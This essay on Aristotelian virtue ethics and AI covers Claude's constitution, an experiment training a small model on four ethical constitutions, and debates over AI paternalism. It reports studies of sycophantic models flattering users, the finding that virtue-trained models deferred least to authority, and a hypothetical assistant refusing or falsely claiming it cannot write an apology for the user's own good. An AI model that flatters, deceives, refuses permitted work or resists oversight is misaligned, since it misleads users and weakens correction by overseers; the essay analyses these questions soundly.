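Ober and Tasioulas conclude that AI systems should be, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase, "intelligent tools, not colleagues", and support this with one of Aristotle's worst arguments, his claim in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. Such people supposedly had enough reason to follow complicated instructions but not enough to deliberate or to recognise what is worth doing, so they needed a master to set their ends. Yet Aristotle admitted that observers could not tell them from anyone else. Slaves talked, planned, and felt pleasure and pain. He also wrote that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Ober and Tasioulas think he clung to the theory because he saw no other way to supply the goods that his ideal community needed.

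AI may give us something like Aristotle's self-weaving shuttle, and using it wrongs nobody as long as it is only a tool. But Ober and Tasioulas argue that people should not try to build machines with human-like reason, and that it would be wrong to use such machines as tools. So nobody could rightly own a machine wise enough to be trusted to choose ends.

The comparison is imperfect, because Aristotle could observe the people he was wrong about, while the evidence about machines is much less clear. It is most useful as a warning about motive, since a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in believing that its product is a tool. The opposite mistake would also do harm if people gave up things they needed for the sake of a machine that felt nothing. Ober and Tasioulas do not rule out that future AI could understand and reason about ends as people do. They therefore offer "intelligent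 tool" as a description of present systems only, and as advice about what to build.

### The case for virtuous machines

The opposite advice, for which Berberich and Diepold (2018) made an early case in *The Virtuous Machine*, is to give machines as much virtue as possible. Machines now learn from experience, as people do when they acquire virtue, so they might learn to act well by imitating good people. A machine with the virtue of temperance would not want to improve itself without limit, which would remove one reason to fear losing control of it. Berberich and Diepold set aside whether such a machine would truly be moral or only simulate morality. An Aristotelian must answer that question to decide whether the machine is virtuous, but it may not matter for safety if the simulation holds up in situations that nobody has tested.

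Wallach and Vallor (2020) argued in *Moral machines* that utility functions, goals and preferences have no ethical significance in themselves, so engineers who work only with these may leave ethics out. In their view, we can be assured that human-level or superintelligent AI is safe only if it embodies "something like virtue or moral character".

This is consistent with Vallor's book, though it may seem to conflict with her description of AI as a mirror. The 2020 chapter concerns what very capable AI would need, while the book denies that present systems have it or are on a direct path to AGI. Vallor does not rule out a good machine, and Story particularly likes her picture of an AGI that is silly, curious and playful.

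Together, though, the two works imply that if the systems Vallor calls mirrors became as capable as people while still lacking virtue, nobody could be sure they were safe. In 2024 she could reply that mirrors would never become that capable. They now have in mathematics, so she needs either to take the danger more seriously or to allow that such systems might acquire something like virtue.

### Claude's constitution

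In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants Claude to have, which it uses in training. Anthropic had previously relied on a list of standalone principles and came to believe that models also need to understand the reasons for them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in the document that they "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". They hope Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and care more about how skilfully it handles real situations than about its ethical theorising. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, calls the document "Aristotelian to its core".

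One of their reasons is about how training generalises. Suppose developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this would not serve the person. Askell and colleagues fear that Claude would come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. This hypothesis about neural networks resembles Aristotle's account of habit.

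Claude still has some rules to follow. Rozenshtein counts seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, alongside at least fourteen values for Claude to weigh. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values, even when it is confident in its reasoning. They ask this because they worry that "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail".

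An Aristotelian might object that a wise agent must be free to judge when a rule should give way. But a newly qualified surgeon can wisely accept supervision, because she knows that neither she nor the hospital can yet be sure of her judgement. Askell and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a good person in Claude's position would accept oversight. The comparison weakens over time, because the surgeon can expect to be trusted eventually, while nobody yet knows what would earn a machine the same trust.

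The document departs most clearly from Ober and Tasioulas over treating AI as a tool. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude and its successors will help to solve humanity's problems "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant". They do not know whether Claude has wellbeing, but they acknowledge that using it to earn revenue raises ethical questions, and they apologise for any unnecessary harm they may be causing it. They are more candid than Aristotle was about slaves, but they do not answer the objection Ober and Tasioulas would make, that Anthropic would have no right to sell Claude's services if Claude became as wise as Askell and colleagues hope.

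Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not match the aim stated in its constitution. Rozenshtein asks, "How do you train *phronesis*?" and answers that no one knows.

### Four constitutions compared

An experiment from June 2026 gives a small part of an answer. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. In tests, more than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then wrote four constitutions. The Consequentialist one was based on judging acts by their results, and the Deontological one was based on Kant. The Virtuous one was Aristotelian and stressed honesty, justice, autonomy and self-worth. The Subordinate one adapted Aristotle's account of the natural slave, so that humans would set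 the agent's ends and the agent would obey.

For each constitution, a larger model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop. The researchers trained copies of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They trained "broad" copies on many kinds of harmful request, and "narrow" copies on only harassment or only illegal acts to test whether the training carried over to other kinds.

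They measured how often each model gave harmful help, and asked it whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as "I aim to live my life striving to develop my virtues". They used the replies to calculate a persona score, with a maximum of 8 for a model that favoured its own ethical outlook over the other three and favoured it more than the other models did.

| Constitution | Safety rank (broad) | Persona score (broad / narrow) |
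|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 1 | 8 / 8 |
| Consequentialist | 2= | 8 / 7 |
| Deontological | 2= | 6 / 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 4 / 5 |

Safety training carried over well. Even the worst narrow model, a Subordinate one trained only on harassment, gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The Virtuous constitution's lead carried over less reliably. Among the models trained only on harassment, the Consequentialist one was the safest.

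The ethical outlooks carried over too, which suggests that training did more than produce a generic good assistant. The best evidence is that the Consequentialist and Deontological models moved in opposite directions. The perfect scores for virtue are weaker evidence, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. Perhaps human writing is full of praise for honesty and courage, in which case Vallor could say that the model was mirroring it.

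None of this measures practical wisdom. Anyone can agree that they strive for virtue, including a con artist. The safety test rewarded refusal, which all reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend for requests of that kind. A harder test would mix cases where refusing is a mistake, such as when a doctor needs to know the maximum dose of a drug, with cases where someone only pretends to be a doctor. It would also need a larger model, since one as small as Mistral-7B may be a poor guide to the systems people now use.

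The results bear on the choice between a servant and an agent with a character of its own. The constitution modelled on Aristotle's slave produced the least safe broad model, perhaps because an agent trained to obey is more easily put to bad use. The Virtuous models were the least willing to defer to authority. Such unwillingness is often admirable in a person, but Anthropic prioritises oversight to guard against it in a machine whose values may be wrong. The researchers did not test whether any of their models would let developers correct it or shut it down.

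## The charge of paternalism and the replies

An AI built to help people flourish would influence how they live, and many of them would never have asked it to. Critics call this paternalism. Whether the charge is fair depends on what "paternalism" means and on how AI influences people when it isn't built to help them flourish.

### What counts as paternalism

According to Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the interference is supposed to be good for them. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own sake is paternalistic. A law against drunk driving is not, because it mainly protects other people. Hiding a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings also counts as interference, because the patient had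 a right to the information.

Dworkin uses "moral paternalism" for interference meant to improve someone's character. He also distinguishes weak paternalists, who correct only people's choice of means, from strong ones, who correct their ends as well. A weak paternalist would force a helmet on a rider who cares more about safety than comfort, while a strong one would also force it on a rider who would rather feel the wind in her hair. Practical wisdom includes knowing which ends are worth pursuing, so Aristotelians may be more tempted than most to correct people's ends.

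Perfectionism differs from paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists base their ethics or politics on an objective account of the good. In politics, they hold that the state or another institution may promote good ways of living. A city that puts on free concerts because music enriches people's lives acts on perfectionist grounds without forcing anyone to attend. Conversely, a weak paternalist can protect a rider without a theory of the good life, because the rider already wants to be safe. An AI company could therefore be perfectionist without being paternalistic, for example by offering a free, optional philosophy tutor.

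### Three complaints

One complaint is that the AI, or the company that trained it, may be wrong about what is good for a user. A model might urge a woman to make up with her brother without any record that he has been borrowing money from her for ten years. Models with longer memories will make fewer such mistakes. But they may still be wrong about what matters in life, and more information about the user will not necessarily correct that.

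Another objection would apply even to an AI that was always right. Kantians think that overruling an adult's decision for that person's own good treats the person as a mere means to that good. Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. If making one's own decisions is part of living well, the AI may also fail to improve the person's life, because the loss of autonomy could outweigh whatever the AI achieved.

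The last complaint is about power. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI that supports flourishing, puts the number of people who use AI systems each month at more than a billion. A meddling relative affects one family, whose members can compare her with other relatives. If a large AI company adopts a mistaken idea of humility, the mistake reaches all its users at once. Even a sound idea could do harm at that scale by making people more alike, since they learn partly from seeing others live differently.

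### The case for neutrality

The American philosopher John Rawls gave liberals their best-known argument for keeping the state out of such matters. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own religion, talents or idea of a good life. Someone who might turn out to be a Catholic, a Buddhist or an atheist would not want the state to promote any of the three. Rawls later added that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about how to live. Because state power belongs to all of them, he argued, they should use it only for reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. People can hold this view, called liberal neutrality, without doubting their own idea of the good life, as a devout Catholic does if she believes her faith is true but thinks the state should not promote it.

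The philosopher Gerald Gaus starts from coercion instead. As *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* explains, he argues that coercion is wrong unless it can be justified, and that political power is always coercive. This argument applies poorly to AI, because there is no legal penalty for ignoring a chat model. Rawls's thought experiment applies better, although he designed it for a society's main institutions. Someone who did not know whether they would be a monk or a stockbroker would want an assistant that could help with either life, especially if only a few companies made assistants and an employer or school might choose one for them.

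Perfectionists reply that people disagree about justice too, yet Rawls lets the state enforce it. A neutralist can answer that a society needs some rules of justice but can do without an official view of the good life. That is a good answer for a state, but a chat model is in a harder position when a user asks whether to forgive her father. It can set out considerations on both sides, but somebody has trained it to raise some before others.

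### Flattery is not neutral either

Defenders of AI for flourishing reply that an AI tuned to please its users also shapes them. The evidence for this is fairly good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

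Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a model over eight turns. The researchers had set the model either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and often described it as objective or fair.

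No group talked to a neutral model, so the experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers found that neutral replies often came across as approval, so a neutral assistant may be difficult to build. They also did not establish who was at fault in the real quarrels, and some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have been in the wrong.

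People also act on advice from models. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, report a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the controls. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. The advice group felt slightly worse than the controls just after the conversation, but no different by the follow-up.

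This does not prove that the advice was useless. The model also gave the controls advice, about their hobbies, so the trial had no comparison group that went without a conversation. The questionnaires covered things like mood, anxiety and job satisfaction, and a few weeks is a short time to judge whether someone's life has improved. Someone who takes good advice to leave a bad job may feel terrible for a month. The trial does suggest that one short conversation can affect what people do, although it relied on self-reports.

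Some evidence is also reassuring. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its justifications were bad. People may also get worse advice elsewhere. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked models' answers above the most popular answers on Reddit.

The counter-charge therefore succeeds against companies that train models to please and call the result neutral. It is weaker against Rawls, because the monk and the stockbroker both need to know when they have treated a friend badly. A neutralist can thus object to flattery too, and can recommend honesty as the remedy without a theory of flourishing. The neutralist and the Aristotelian still disagree about a user who has all the facts, sees that he hurt his friend, and does not mind.

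### Aristotelians as liberals

Ober and Tasioulas reject neutrality but consider themselves liberals. They side with John Stuart Mill, T. H. Green and Joseph Raz, who wanted the state to promote flourishing and counted freedom as an important part of it. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, which people had traditionally seen as opposed. Ober and Tasioulas argue that a virtuous person freely chooses good options for the reasons that make them good, so a coerced choice cannot be virtuous. They add that good lives take many forms, which leaves people a lot of room to choose.

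The argument about coercion is weaker than it seems. A man who stays sober only because the law forbids drink has not shown temperance, but Aristotle thought that people become temperate by first acting temperately, and Ober and Tasioulas themselves describe law as part of a community's education. Coercion today might therefore help to produce virtue later. The argument also doesn't rule out ordinary paternalism about health, because a helmet saves a life whether or not the rider is virtuous. Mill's own rule is stronger. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), he wrote that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him.

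Nudges are harder to rule out because they are not coercive. They change what people are likely to choose while leaving every option open, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Suppose an AI company secretly made its model duller after midnight so that users would go to bed. Ober and Tasioulas could say that a user who went to bed out of boredom had shown no virtue, since he did not act for the reasons that make sleep a good idea. The company could not then claim to have improved his character, but he would still benefit from the sleep.

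Liberal Aristotelians need another argument to object to the secrecy. Dworkin considers the idea that a hidden nudge limits someone's autonomy if they would reject it on finding out and it would then stop working. The duller answers would probably limit autonomy by this test, but a message saying that it is past midnight would not. Telling people about a nudge may not weaken it much, either. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice remained just as effective after researchers told people about it. Liberal Aristotelians can therefore oppose hidden defaults, but they have to value autonomy for itself as well as for its part in virtue. Ober and Tasioulas do call autonomy a vital dimension of a flourishing life.

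Aristotelians who accept many kinds of good life can count both the scientist's and the care worker's as good, but not that of a man who can afford to gamble online all day and wants to do nothing else. Ober and Tasioulas can appeal to toleration, which they think should go beyond respecting people's rights. A neutralist would say that the gambler is entitled to more than tolerance.

### Asking for a coach

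Another reply is to let people decide whether they want help. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a product along these lines. They want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode designed and tested for long-term well-being. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or change the mode. Days or weeks later, companies would ask willing users about things like regret and progress towards their goals.

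On Dworkin's definition, an intervention is not paternalistic if the person consents to it. Consent alone does not turn flourishing back into a preference. A patient's agreement makes an operation permissible without making it good for her health. Likewise, an Aristotelian can think that patience is good for a student whatever the student thinks of it, and that nobody should coach him in it without his permission.

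The difficulty is what the coach aims at. If it works from users' own goals, and its makers judge it by whether users have regrets, it serves their preferences over months instead of minutes. Russell could happily build such a coach. But the malnourished women Nussbaum described, who thought their health was normal, might have reported no regrets. Anderson and colleagues may not mind this, since they decline to commit to any one philosophical doctrine. An Aristotelian would want the coach to question some of the users' goals as well. Users can agree to that too, just as people who enter a monastery or hire a demanding piano teacher ask someone to change what they want. They can choose who teaches them, but their choice doesn't determine what is worth learning.

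The people who most need a coach may also be the least likely to choose one. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the flattering model was fair, so they would have had little reason to look for another. Many employees also fail to join a pension plan unless their employer enrols them automatically. An AI company could turn the coach on by default, but people who never open the settings would not have consented to it. It could instead make every new user choose a role, but the labels would still influence the choice, since a role called "coach" is more appealing than the same role called "nag". Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and framing can steer people even when a mode is optional, and they want someone to audit these design choices.

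Vallor's work gives another reason to ask people first, since choosing a coach could be part of the intentional self-direction she counts as moral self-cultivation. But she does not expect individuals to manage alone, which suggests that institutions should offer good tools and leave people to do the practising. A machine could help them practise, but if Vallor is right that today's systems only sound wise, people should not treat it as a model of wisdom.

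### A theory of the chooser

The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists interested in flourishing, published an essay in 2026 that criticises Anthropic for taking far more care over Claude's character than over its effect on users. The essay's author asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether using Claude leaves people better able to think without it. Clark said the company had not measured this. The author wants AI companies to have a theory "not of the good life, but of the chooser". Anthropic hesitates to tell people how to live because it respects their different traditions, but this respect assumes that people can choose among them, and there is little point in keeping every option open if they lose that ability.

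This proposal should appeal even to people who dislike nudges. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes antipaternalists as accepting, at most, efforts to strengthen people's capacity to choose well.

Whether the proposal avoids a theory of the good life depends on how much choosing it requires of people. A modest version would protect people's ability to understand their options, weigh them, and leave a way of life that no longer suits them. Rawls could accept this, because people need these abilities whatever they choose. The essay goes further. It expresses worry about users who let Claude finish their thoughts, and admiration for conservatories and surgical residencies, which require people to practise a skill themselves. A man who takes every big decision to his rabbi, or to a machine, falls short of this ideal even if he could stop whenever he liked. A company that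 discouraged him from doing so would be promoting a particular view of how to live.

In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) points out that perfectionism favours liberty if autonomy is one of the goods it promotes. The demanding theory of the chooser is this kind of perfectionism. It may be a good one, but its supporters have to defend it against people who would rather rely on others.

Brendan McCord, who chairs the Cosmos Institute, had been more open about this in his reply to Ober and Tasioulas. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he argued that Aristotle needs a liberal corrective, and that liberalism needs Aristotle to keep people from sinking into "the passive satisfaction of algorithmically seeded preferences". He also remarked that an automatic toilet flusher "removes the tiniest act of virtue". If that is true, some losses of virtue hardly matter, and a theory of the chooser has to specify which abilities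 are worth protecting. The experiments in which people did worse at fractions after losing their AI assistant are only slightly relevant, because few people need fractions to decide how to live.

### An apology to a friend

Suppose a man forgets his promise to help a friend move house and asks a chat model to write her an apology. The table applies Dworkin's three conditions to four possible assistants.

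| What the assistant does | Interferes with his choice? | Without his consent? | Only for his own good? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the apology | No | No | No | No |
| Writes it and asks how her day went without him | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Refuses, so that he will find his own words | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Coaches him, because he chose coaching | Possibly | No | Yes | No |

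Asking the question is not paternalistic, because he already has his letter and can ignore the question. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that includes interfering with how someone makes decisions. Asking one question hardly interferes in that way, though asking ten designed to make him feel guilty might.

The refusal is the hardest to classify. If another friend declined to write the letter, she would not be restricting his liberty, because he has no claim on her help. He may have a claim on an assistant that he pays to write letters, and then the refusal looks more like interference. The reason for the refusal matters too. If the assistant refuses because the friend he wronged deserves an apology in his own words, it is acting for that friend's good rather than his, and Dworkin's third condition fails. If it pretends that it cannot write apologies so that he will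 have to learn, it is plainly paternalistic, because lying is a clear case of interference.

Suppose a user chose in January to be coached by an AI, and tonight he asks it for help with a letter of apology. The coach may ask him what he is sorry for before it helps with a sentence. This is not paternalistic as long as he still consents to coaching. If he now just wants the letter, a coach that ignored him would be acting without his consent, which is why Anderson and colleagues let users overrule it.

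An assistant can avoid paternalism and still serve its user poorly. Suppose a man asks for a letter apologising to a woman he let down. An assistant that simply writes it does what he asked, but he may get no better at apologising. If the assistant first asks what he is sorry for, he can answer in a few seconds, and the question might remind him that she had to carry a sofa downstairs with her elderly father. But if he is writing in his second language, and knows exactly what he is sorry for and needs help only with the grammar, the assistant that simply writes the letter serves him best.
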